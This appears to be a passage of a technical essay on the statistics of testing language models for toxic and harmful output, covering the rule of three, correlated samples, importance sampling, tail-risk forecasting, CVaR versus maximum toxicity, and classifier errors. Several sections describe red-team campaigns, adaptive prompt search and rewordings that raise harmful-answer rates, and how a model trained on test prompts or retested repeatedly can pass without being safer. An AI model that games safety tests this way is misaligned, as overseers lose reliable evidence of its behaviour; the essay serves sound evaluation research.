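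*Cedille* (Müller and Laurent, 2022), a paper on a French language model of the same name, gives an example of this dependence on test size. Müller and Laurent had several models generate text without a prompt and scored it with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. Cedille's expected maximum toxicity over 100 outputs was 0.48. Because this is just under 0.5, they concluded that the model's worst content "is not expected to be toxic". That conclusion holds at most for 100 outputs, and even then many single draws of 100 could have gone over 0.5, because 0.48 is an average over repeated draws. After 10,000 outputs, all the models except Cedille and another French model had an expected maximum of 1.0.

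### The rule of three

Testers who have a clean result need to reason in the other direction, from the result to the failure rate. They can do this by asking which failure rates would have made a clean result unlikely. If "unlikely" means a probability of 5%, the borderline rate solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

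$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If n independent outputs include no failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 outputs with no failure, the rate could still be as high as about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 outputs with no failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the test needs about 46,000.

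"95% confidence" means that a model whose failure rate was at or above the limit would have passed no more than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit.

Drug trials have the same problem when no patient has a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require companies to use the rule of three in that situation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that reviewers who read "no serious adverse effects were seen" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. In a toxicity test, thoroughness depends on the scorer. If the scorer misses half of the harmful outputs, 300 clean scores are compatible with a harmful output rate as high as about 2%, rather than 1%.

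A developer can use the rule to choose the size of a test. If the highest tolerable failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the test needs about 3,000 independent outputs. But a model that fails once per 10,000 outputs, a tenth of that rate, would still have a 26% chance of producing at least one failure among the 3,000 and being held back.

### How much a pass should change the developer's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, assesses the value of a clean result differently. She works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company with a commercial interest in how people judge security testing, but readers can check her argument because it is simple arithmetic.

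Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model is unsafe and that it is acceptably safe. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is acceptably safe. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence of safety.

Her main example has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Suppose an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of the prompts and a safe one on half as many, 0.05%. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is

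$$\left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520}\approx 0.77$$

A developer who considered the two hypotheses equally likely before the test should lower the probability of the unsafe one only from 50% to about 44% after the clean result. By the exact version of the rule of three, the result is also compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.57%, more than five times the unsafe model's.

The same 520 prompts are much more useful for detecting common failures. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%, the unsafe model is only 0.07 times as likely as the safe one to pass all 520, and a pass lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 7%. Kaur therefore objects to the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. If the safe model fails half as often as the unsafe one, a tenfold shift in the odds takes 458 prompts when the unsafe model fails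 on 1% of them, 4,602 when it fails on 0.1%, and 46,049 when it fails on 0.01%.

Her formulas also imply that a release criterion based on maximum toxicity can reject a model because of a result that makes it more likely to be safe. An unsafe model that fails on 1% of prompts would fail about five times in 520, and a safe one that fails on 0.5% would fail two or three times. A single failure is fewer than expected from either, so it lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 13%. When failures are rarer, a single one can instead be evidence that the model is unsafe. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it raises the odds of that by a factor of 1.54.

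These examples all assume that unsafe models fail twice as often as safe ones, but some tests separate the two much better. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign, meaning a sustained attempt by an expert or a program to provoke harmful output, that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. At the 0.1% and 0.05% failure rates, a model would have to pass roughly 4,400 fixed prompts to provide as much evidence.

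A test is informative only if safe and unsafe models respond to it differently. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of safe models as well as 90% of unsafe ones, the ratio is exactly 1, and the testers learn nothing from an unsuccessful campaign about which kind of model they have. They also learn nothing from prompts so mild that no model responds with abuse.

Testers can check this by running their prompts on a model they know is abusive, which Kaur calls a positive control, and on one they consider acceptable. She admits that the second rate is hard to estimate, that her success rates are illustrative, and that her failure rates are assumed.

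### Why samples from one prompt are not independent trials

The calculations so far assume independent trials, but 25 samples from one prompt are not independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that outputs from one prompt share its difficulty, its topic and its effect on the model, so their scores tend to be correlated.

In an extreme case, 1% of prompts always lead to abusive output and the other 99% never do. A test with one sample from each of 300 prompts would have a 5% chance of a clean result. A test with 25 samples from each of 12 prompts also scores 300 outputs, but its chance of a clean result would be $0.99^{12}$, or 89%, because the other 24 samples from a prompt add no information after the first.

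Real prompts are less extreme. Statisticians describe how similar the outputs from one prompt are with the intra-cluster correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if they are no more alike than outputs from different prompts and 1 if they always agree. With $m$ samples per prompt, $n$ outputs are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At $\rho=0$ this is the number of outputs, and at $\rho=1$ it is the number of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a similar correction as a "sliding scale" between these two cases.

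Even a weak correlation makes a large difference. Kaur calculates a divisor of 3.4 for 25 samples per prompt and a correlation of 0.1. Three hundred outputs would then count as about 88, and the rule of three would give a limit of 3.4% instead of 1%. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, measured a stronger correlation of 0.258 with 20 outputs per prompt, so its 2,400 outputs counted as 407. The correlation for toxicity could be higher or lower.

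The formula is only an approximation for rare failures, and Kaur recommends a statistical model in which the failure rate varies from prompt to prompt. But testers can't estimate how strongly failures cluster from a test with no failures. They have to take the correlation from an earlier test that had some, or assume a cautious value. Prompts can also resemble each other, for instance if testers wrote 300 of them from ten templates, and the same correction then applies to each template's prompts.

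Reports that mix up prompts and outputs can be impossible to interpret. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal, a failure rate of 1.2% per prompt (95% confidence interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic drew five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Each flagged prompt could have produced one to five harmful responses, so the failure rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

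If testers can collect only 300 outputs, one sample from each of 300 prompts gives the tightest limit on the overall failure rate, but a single sample shows little about any one prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict on a single response from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, agreed 92.5% of the time with the majority verdict over 20 responses to the same prompt. With three responses, agreement rose to 95%, and the paper recommends at least three samples per prompt.

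This advice does not apply to a maximum, which depends on the minority of bad responses that a majority vote ignores. If a prompt leads to abuse in one of 20 samples, a majority vote classifies it as safe, but a hostile user can keep trying. Three samples would include an abusive response only 14% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding one takes 59 samples.

### Ten thousand samples per prompt

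In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how many failures a small number of samples can miss. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without any of the tricks attackers use to get around safety training. For each request, they first generated one output by always picking the most likely token, then drew 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1.

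| Model | Prompts with a harmful output, one output each | Prompts with a harmful output, 10,000 samples each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A developer who tested Llama-3.1-8B with one output per prompt would have seen harmful answers to about five of the 313 requests. With 10,000 outputs per prompt, the model gave harmful answers to about 232. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same score with one output per prompt, but their scores were ten percentage points apart with 10,000.

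These figures measure harmfulness, not toxicity. The judging model rated whether an output gave harmful help, however polite its wording. The percentages therefore can't be used as toxicity results, but the probability argument still applies to toxicity because it only requires each output to pass or fail.

Some of the increase may come from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one output in 10,000 would flag at least one output for about 63% of the prompts. But the same judge flagged at least one Olmo-3-7B output for only 17.9% of the prompts, so its mistakes can explain most of Llama's 74.0% only if it made them much more often on Llama's outputs.

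Drawing 10,000 samples for every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations, which shifts it towards harmful answers. They draw samples from this version and then correct for the fact that it produces such answers too often. If $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the samples, the estimate for the original model is

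$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}h(x_i)\,\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the sample is harmful and 0 if not. In an invented example, half of the unsafe version's samples are harmful, and each of these texts is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original model. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including one such failure. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often don't have. Its estimates for much rarer failures are hard to verify, because the comparison used only 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt.

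### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

Even perfect estimates for the tested prompts don't cover the prompts that users will send later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how bad the worst of these will be. They measure each query by its elicitation probability, which is the probability that one output from it shows the unwanted behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries gives an idea of what a one-in-a-thousand query looks like, but 100,000 queries from users will also include some that are much rarer and possibly much worse.

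Their forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value approaches one of three types of distribution as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel, for which the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises. On a logarithmic scale, this is a straight line, which they can extend beyond the test:

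1. They measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each of the $m$ test queries.
2. They convert each probability to a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which is higher for riskier queries.
3. They keep the ten highest scores and, for each, note the share $S$ of test queries that score at least as high.
4. They fit a straight line, $\ln S=a\psi+b$, to the ten points.
5. To forecast the worst of $n$ queries, they find the score that a share of $1/n$ should exceed, which is $\psi_n=-(\ln n+b)/a$.
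6. They convert this score back to a probability, $p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the tenth-riskiest has 1 in a million, and the eight between them lie on a straight line. The tenth-riskiest query represents the worst one expected among 100 queries. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries therefore raises the worst probability from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, which divides the exponent by 1.5. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent by 1.5 again.

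| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers. But someone who found the worst of 100,000 queries could expect a harmful answer after trying it about 60 times.

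Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, so they too measured harmfulness, not toxicity. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

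The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, even though 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. A developer can use such forecasts as a warning that a model with no failures on a limited set of prompts may still fail on a larger set, but they are too unreliable to serve as the release criterion.

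The researchers acknowledge that a line through only ten points is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. Ten points also make it hard to check the choice of distribution. Statisticians tell the three types apart by a shape parameter, which is zero for Gumbel, positive if extreme values are more common, and negative if the values have an upper limit. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard formula for the error in estimating this parameter. With ten values, the standard error is about 0.32 when the true shape is Gumbel, which is too large to confirm that Gumbel was the right choice.

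Most of these experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate directly from the model. A toxicity test has no single target sentence, so testers would have to estimate each prompt's elicitation probability by repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale, using a keyword to identify useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

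### What more samples cannot fix

All these methods depend on users' prompts resembling the tested ones. If a model is abusive only in response to one kind of prompt and the test doesn't include that kind, even a million clean outputs can't show how often users will see abuse. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate for the testers' mix of prompts, and applying that limit to another mix requires a separate argument.

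Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 with each other but less than 0.06 with the real queries. This gap is unsurprising, since most people don't send harmful requests. Kaur points out that the test prompts could still resemble real attacks, but she knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

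Small changes in wording can also matter. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make the requests more likely to elicit harmful answers. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B's probability of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewording. If ten thousand sampled answers to the original wording had all been harmless, they would have accurately indicated a low risk for that wording but badly understated the risk when the same question was worded differently.

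Attackers adapt their prompts to the model's responses, so the failure rate on a fixed set of prompts doesn't show how often they will succeed. Testers can imitate them with an automated prompt search, but the results depend heavily on the search method. *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested five methods on the same model, and the measured toxicity of the model's responses ranged from 0.158 to 0.651. A model may therefore pass because the search was too weak to find the prompts that make it fail.

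A failure rate is also harder to estimate from search results. If an expert makes 100 attempts and learns from each one, Kaur counts them as one trial because they are not independent. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others because it covered the wrong prompts.

Finally, developers may have trained a model on the test prompts, or on others like them. Suppose a model fails on three of 300 prompts, the developer trains it to refuse those three, and it then passes all 300. The rule of three no longer applies, because the developer changed the model to fit these prompts. The model may have learned to refuse three phrasings and still respond to the same requests in another language or as part of a role-play. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some prompts secret, and that developers report how much better a model does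 on known attacks than on new ones.

Secret prompts stop being a fair test once the developer has used the results to fix the model, so every retest needs new ones. Even with new prompts, each retest gives the model another chance to pass by luck. If the fixes don't help and the model still fails on 1% of prompts, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten new sets of 300 prompts.

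## Measures between the average and the maximum

One abusive output in 1,000 barely changes average toxicity, but it can determine the maximum. A developer who wants a measure between the two can use a high quantile, the exceedance rate, conditional value at risk (CVaR), or the chance of at least one toxic output in $k$ attempts. All of these put more weight on bad outputs than the average does, but the choice among them can change which of two models the developer releases.

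### Quantiles, exceedance rates and CVaR

Suppose a test produces $n$ outputs with scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, and let $\beta$ be the share of outputs that counts as the tail, for example the worst 1%. The matching quantile, which financial risk managers call value at risk (VaR), is the lowest score $\ell$ such that at least a share $1-\beta$ of the outputs score $\ell$ or less:

$$\text{VaR}=\min\Big\{\ell:\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}[s_i\le \ell]\ \ge\ 1-\beta\Big\}$$

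With 1,000 outputs and a tail of 1%, the quantile is the eleventh-highest score. It stays the same whether the ten higher-scoring outputs are mildly rude or threaten to kill someone.

If $c$ of the $n$ outputs score above the threshold $t$, the exceedance rate is $c/n$. A limit on the quantile is the same rule as a limit on the exceedance rate:

$$\text{VaR}\le t\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{c}{n}\le\beta$$

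Requiring the 99% quantile to be at most 0.5 passes and fails the same models as requiring that at most 1% of outputs score above 0.5. With $\beta=0$, the rule becomes a limit on the maximum.

CVaR also depends on how bad the tail is, because it is the average score within it. If the testers sort the scores from highest to lowest and the tail holds $m=\beta n$ outputs, then

$$\text{CVaR}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_{(i)}$$

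where $s_{(1)}$ is the highest score. When $\beta n$ is not a whole number, testers can use an equivalent formula from Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a framework for deciding whether a company can rely on an AI agent for a given job:

$$\text{CVaR}=\min_{\eta}\Big[\eta+\frac{1}{\beta n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(s_i-\eta,\,0)\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is a trial cut-off. For each cut-off, the testers add up how far the scores exceed it, divide by the size of the tail, and add the cut-off itself. The CVaR is the lowest result over all cut-offs. With 1,050 outputs and a tail of 1%, the CVaR counts the ten worst outputs in full and the eleventh at half weight.

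### At least one failure in k attempts

A user who sends the same prompt $k$ times gets at least one toxic output with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the prompt's failure rate. Testers don't know $p$, but if $c$ of their $n$ samples were toxic, they can estimate this probability for any $k$ up to $n$ as

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick $k$ samples out of $n$, and the numerator is the number of ways to do so without picking a toxic one. With two toxic samples out of 25 and $k=5$, the estimate is 1 − 33,649/53,130, or 36.7%. Replacing $p$ with $c/n$ would give 34.1%, and this shortcut produces estimates that are too low on average.

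The estimate averaged over prompts equals the exceedance rate for single outputs when $k=1$ and toxicity probability when $k=n$. A prompt with no toxic samples gets an estimate of zero for every $k$, so the rule of three is still needed to put an upper bound on the true rate when no toxic samples are found.

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used this estimator for coding agents, running each task four times and recording harm as yes or no. The chance of at least one harmful run was 46.0% in one attempt, 51.0% in two, 53.4% in three and 55.0% in four. If every task had been equally risky and the runs independent, it would have reached about 91% in four. The actual increase was small because most tasks led to harm either in all four runs or in none.

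The rise also differed between models. For GPT-5.5, the rate went from 59.9% in one attempt to 67.4% in four, and for Qwen3.7-Max it went from 59.0% to 73.8%. The two models look equally safe to someone who tries once, but not to someone who tries four times. (The comparison is rough, because the two models did not run on exactly the same set of tasks.)

Toxicity results show similar clustering. Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *CFL*, trained GPT-2 to avoid words that make a sentence more toxic, then drew 25 continuations for each prompt in Gehman and colleagues' dataset. Before this training, 13.4% of continuations of toxic prompts were toxic. If the samples had been independent and the prompts equally risky, about 97% of these prompts would have had at least one toxic continuation, but only 74.9% did.

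After the training, the exceedance rate fell to 12.6%, but the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation rose to 75.7%. Both changes are under one percentage point, so they may be partly due to chance. On non-toxic prompts, the exceedance rate fell from 2.6% to 1.5%, and the share with at least one toxic continuation fell from 26.9% to 19.1%.

### Two models with opposite verdicts

Suppose testers draw 1,000 outputs from each of two invented models, A and C, unrelated to the earlier models with those letters. Model A's highest toxicity score is 0.92, and its next nine are all 0.40. Model C's ten highest scores are all 0.55. Every other output from either model scores 0.05.

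| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| 99% quantile | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 99.5% quantile | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0.452 | 0.55 |
| Exceedance rate, threshold 0.5 | 0.1% | 1% |
| At least one above 0.5 in 25 random outputs | 2.5% | 22% |
| Maximum toxicity | 0.92 | 0.55 |

A developer who requires a CVaR of at most 0.5 would release A and hold back C, while one who requires a maximum toxicity of at most 0.6 would do the opposite.

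The CVaR limit protects users against frequent, moderate abuse. Model C, which produces ten times as many outputs above 0.5 as A, fails this limit, but A passes even though one of its outputs could be a death threat. The limit on the maximum protects users against a single severe output, so A fails it, while C passes despite its ten milder insults. A developer worried about both kinds of abuse can require both limits, and then neither model passes.

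CVaR is still an average, so milder outputs in the tail can offset severe ones. If it is taken over the worst 1% of outputs and the limit is 0.5, a model could pass even if up to five in 1,000 of its outputs had the highest possible score of 1 and the rest scored 0.

### Repeated tests, scoring errors and attackers

A repeated test can reverse these verdicts. Suppose the shares in the example are the models' true rates, so that A produces a 0.92 once per 1,000 outputs on average and C a 0.55 once per 100. The chance that each model passes a new test of 1,000 independent outputs is then roughly:

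| Release criterion | Model A passes | Model C passes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum toxicity at most 0.6 | 37% | 100% |
| CVaR of the worst 1% at most 0.5 | 80% | 46% |
| At most 0.5% of outputs above 0.5 | nearly 100% | 7% |

The maximum is unstable for A, whose worst output appears in only some tests, but very stable for C. The exceedance rate gives the most consistent verdicts here, partly because both models are far from its limit. CVaR does badly on C because a test may include nine or fewer of C's 0.55 outputs. Outputs scoring 0.05 then fill the rest of the worst ten, and the estimate drops to 0.50 or lower.

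A single scoring error changes most of these measures less than it changes the maximum. If the scorer mistakenly gives one of A's harmless outputs a 0.99, maximum toxicity rises to 0.99, the 99.5% quantile stays at 0.40, and the exceedance rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. The chance of at least one toxic output in 25 rises from 2.5% to 4.9%. CVaR rises from 0.452 to 0.511, so A would fail at a limit of 0.5. One error can change CVaR by at most $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of outputs in the tail, so the largest possible change is 0.1 with ten outputs and 0.01 with a hundred.

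As a test grows, its maximum tends to rise, whereas quantiles, exceedance rates and CVaR settle towards fixed values. The chance of at least one failure depends on $k$, and extra samples only make its estimate more precise. CVaR estimates tend to be too low in small tests. Model A's true value is 0.452, but the average estimate from 1,000 outputs would be about 0.41. If the test has fewer than $1/\beta$ outputs, the tail holds less than one output and the CVaR estimate equals the maximum. For example, the CVaR estimate for the worst 1% of 50 outputs is the score of the single worst output.

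None of these measures protects against a hostile user who has found the prompt behind A's 0.92 and keeps sending it. A quantile limit gives the weakest protection, because it doesn't restrict how severe the outputs above it can be. A limit on the probability of at least one failure in $k$ attempts accounts for retries, but only up to $k$ attempts. If testers average that probability over prompts, the limit also doesn't account for a user who chooses the worst prompt.

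A developer can lower any measure based on a share of outputs by adding harmless prompts, as with the average. If the developer adds 1,000 outputs that score 0.05 to model C's results, the worst 1% grows to 20 outputs, ten that score 0.55 and ten that score 0.05. CVaR falls from 0.55 to 0.30 and C passes, although its maximum is still 0.55.

### Upper confidence bounds and "insufficient evidence"

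Because a model with a true CVaR of 0.55 can pass a limit of 0.5 in nearly half of all tests, the estimate alone is weak evidence. Chatrath and colleagues require an upper confidence bound below the limit, which they calculate with the bootstrap, a method that reuses the test's own results:

1. Draw results at random from the test, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test.
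2. Calculate the CVaR of this new set.
3. Repeat many times, and take a high percentile of the CVaRs, such as the 95th, as the upper bound.

If the testers drew several outputs per prompt, they have to resample prompts and keep each prompt's outputs together, because outputs from the same prompt are not independent. Model A, with one output per prompt, has an estimate of 0.452, which is under the limit of 0.5, but its 95% bound is about 0.56, so it no longer passes.

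The bootstrap works poorly for rare outputs because resampling can't produce a score higher than the highest in the test. A test of model A misses the 0.92 output 37% of the time, and the bound is then at most 0.40, below the true CVaR of 0.452. The nominal 95% bound would therefore be too low in at least 37% of tests.

Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that tail estimates are weak when few results fall in the tail, and propose reporting the number of tail results along with the estimate and its bound. If the test is too small to give a precise enough bound, the verdict should be "insufficient evidence", and the developer should not relax the limit to get a pass. The developer also has to set the tail share, limit and confidence level before seeing the results. The proposal concerns losses from agents' mistakes at work, such as the cost of correcting them, but toxicity scores can replace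 losses in the formulas.

The proposal does not give a minimum number of tail results, but testers could use the rule of three to choose one. After 1,000 independent outputs, they can't rule out that up to 0.3% of the model's outputs, nearly a third of the worst 1%, would score higher than anything in the test. With $m$ outputs in the tail, up to about $3/m$ of the tail could score higher than anything in the test. A minimum of 100 outputs in the tail would reduce this share to 3%, but a test with a 1% tail would then need 10,000 independent outputs.

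### How much of the tail to count

The tail share can decide the verdict. For models A and C, CVaR changes as follows when the testers count more of the 1,000 outputs:

| Outputs in the tail | Model A | Model C | Verdict at a limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 (0.1%) | 0.92 | 0.55 | Hold both |
| Worst 2 (0.2%) | 0.66 | 0.55 | Hold both |
| Worst 5 (0.5%) | 0.504 | 0.55 | Hold both |
| Worst 10 (1%) | 0.452 | 0.55 | Release A, hold C |
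| Worst 20 (2%) | 0.251 | 0.30 | Release both |
| All 1,000 | 0.054 | 0.055 | Release both |

Model A is worse if the tail has three outputs or fewer, and model C is worse if the tail has four or more. Only tails of six to eleven outputs lead to the decision to release A and hold C.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that no single tail share is likely to suit every use. They associate small shares with uses such as medical advice, where even a rare severe failure may be unacceptable, and larger shares with casual conversation and creative writing, where too much caution makes a model less useful. They therefore train one model whose caution users can adjust afterward. This doesn't help a developer who needs one fixed release criterion, and the developer would have to test the model at each setting offered.

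Developers can choose the share by estimating how much more common hostile users could make the worst outputs. CVaR with a tail of 1% equals the average score after an opponent has made the worst outputs up to 100 times as common as in the test. For model A, the output scoring 0.92 would then make up 10% of the total and outputs scoring 0.40 the other 90%, so the average would be 0.452. A tail of 10% corresponds to a factor of ten. The plain average corresponds to no hostile influence, and the maximum corresponds to an opponent with no limit on this factor. But developers rarely know the factor before release, and it could jump once someone posts a working prompt online.

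The criterion also has to specify which outputs the tail comes from. Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR separately for each prompt's outputs and then average over prompts. With 25 samples per prompt and a tail of 4%, the tail is each prompt's single worst output, so for toxicity scores this version is identical to expected maximum toxicity. A severe failure on one prompt in 1,000 would hardly change this average. The notation can also be confusing, because Liu and colleagues write the worst 1% as a level of 0.01 while Chatrath and colleagues write it as 0.99.

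### Does the criticism behind WInToRe hold?

Wang and colleagues proposed WInToRe in 2023 because they saw four faults in expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability. One, mentioned earlier, is that neither measure reflects what share of a prompt's samples are toxic. That fault is real, but the exceedance rate for single outputs already corrects it.

They also object that the two measures can conflict, and one of their two examples is correct. If most prompts' highest scores are slightly above 0.5, toxicity probability is close to 100% while expected maximum toxicity is only a little over 0.5. Their other example, in which a few extremely toxic outputs produce a high expected maximum but a low toxicity probability, can't happen. If 10% of prompts have a highest score above 0.5, expected maximum toxicity is at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and it gets near that only if nearly all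 the other prompts' highest scores are just under 0.5.

The objection that the results depend on the threshold and the number of samples is only partly right for expected maximum toxicity, which depends on the number of samples but has no threshold. This dependence makes studies hard to compare, but it can be useful in a release test because a user who makes 25 attempts is more likely to get abusive output than a user who makes one.

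The remaining objection is that both measures leave out how toxic the inputs were. WInToRe includes this by subtracting output toxicity from input toxicity, so higher scores count as safer. If all models get the same inputs, input toxicity doesn't affect their ranking. But if WInToRe were a release criterion, a developer could raise a model's score by adding very abusive prompts that the model reliably refuses. A model whose outputs average 0.10 in toxicity would score about 0.10 on prompts that average 0.20, and about 0.70 on prompts that average 0.80.

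An ordinary average doesn't show how high the highest score is, even though every score contributes to it. So when Wang and colleagues claim that WInToRe still reflects the maximum because every output's score contributes to it, their reason is not enough.

In their tests of captioning models, the reversal between CLIP-ViL and OFA described earlier extends to a third model, VinVL:

| Captioning model | Images with at least one toxic caption in ten | WInToRe (higher is safer) |
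|---|---|---|
| OFA | 3.41% | 90.16% |
| VinVL | 2.06% | 89.56% |
| CLIP-ViL | 0.74% | 88.99% |

WInToRe and toxicity probability rank these three models in opposite orders. All three received the same images, so CLIP-ViL's captions must have scored about 0.012 higher than OFA's on average, even though far fewer images led CLIP-ViL to produce a caption scoring above 0.5. The two measures rank the other six models in the same order, and each of those models gave a toxic caption for more than 11% of the images. The rankings therefore differ only for the three least toxic models, which a developer would be most likely to consider for release.

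## How toxicity classifiers err

Every measure described so far, from the average to the maximum, relies on accurate toxicity scores. But a classifier can rate a harmless sentence at 0.9 and a hateful one at 0.1, and no formula applied to the scores afterwards can correct these errors. Many of them result from how people build classifiers, so a developer can often predict which kinds of output a classifier will get wrong.

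### How people build a scorer

Errors can enter at every step of building a toxicity scorer. A company or research group defines toxicity, collects texts, has people label them, trains a classifier to predict the labels, and rescales the classifier's output to a number from 0 to 1.

Jigsaw's published definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave the discussion. According to the 2026 review of Perspective API by Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for labelling the training data required only one of these conditions. The classifier therefore learned a broader concept than the published one. Pooling datasets blurs the concept further. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) uses three datasets labelled for hate speech, offensiveness and toxicity, and calls all three "toxic" on the grounds that the criteria are similar.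 But "You're an idiot" is toxic by Jigsaw's definition and is not hate speech, which attacks people for characteristics such as race or religion.

People also disagree about the same text. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) analysed 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset of news-site comments rated by crowd workers. Most comments had four raters, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of them called it toxic or very toxic. Yue and Vance picked one rater per comment at random and compared that rater's judgement with the majority of the others. The single rater flagged 60% of the comments that the others considered toxic and 6.5% of the rest. A classifier that imitated one rater perfectly would therefore appear to miss two in five toxic comments. The raters also saw each comment without the one it answered, so they could not recognise insults that depend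 on the earlier comment.

A toxicity classifier learns whatever features correlate with the label "toxic" in its training data, whether or not they make a text toxic. If most training comments that contain the word "gay" are insults, the word alone will raise a text's score. Gehman and colleagues report an area under the curve of 0.97 for the version of Perspective API they used, which means that a randomly chosen toxic comment outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 97% of the time. That classifier learned from comments on Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, so it may do worse on text from a language model.

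Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective API's toxicity judgments with their own. Three of them judged 100 web texts and 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand. They agreed with the API on 88% of the web texts but only 80% of the GPT-2 outputs, and the correlation with its scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. With 100 texts of each kind, the eight-point gap in agreement could be partly chance. The figures also don't show how many disagreements were false positives and how many were missed harms, which matters a great deal for a release test.

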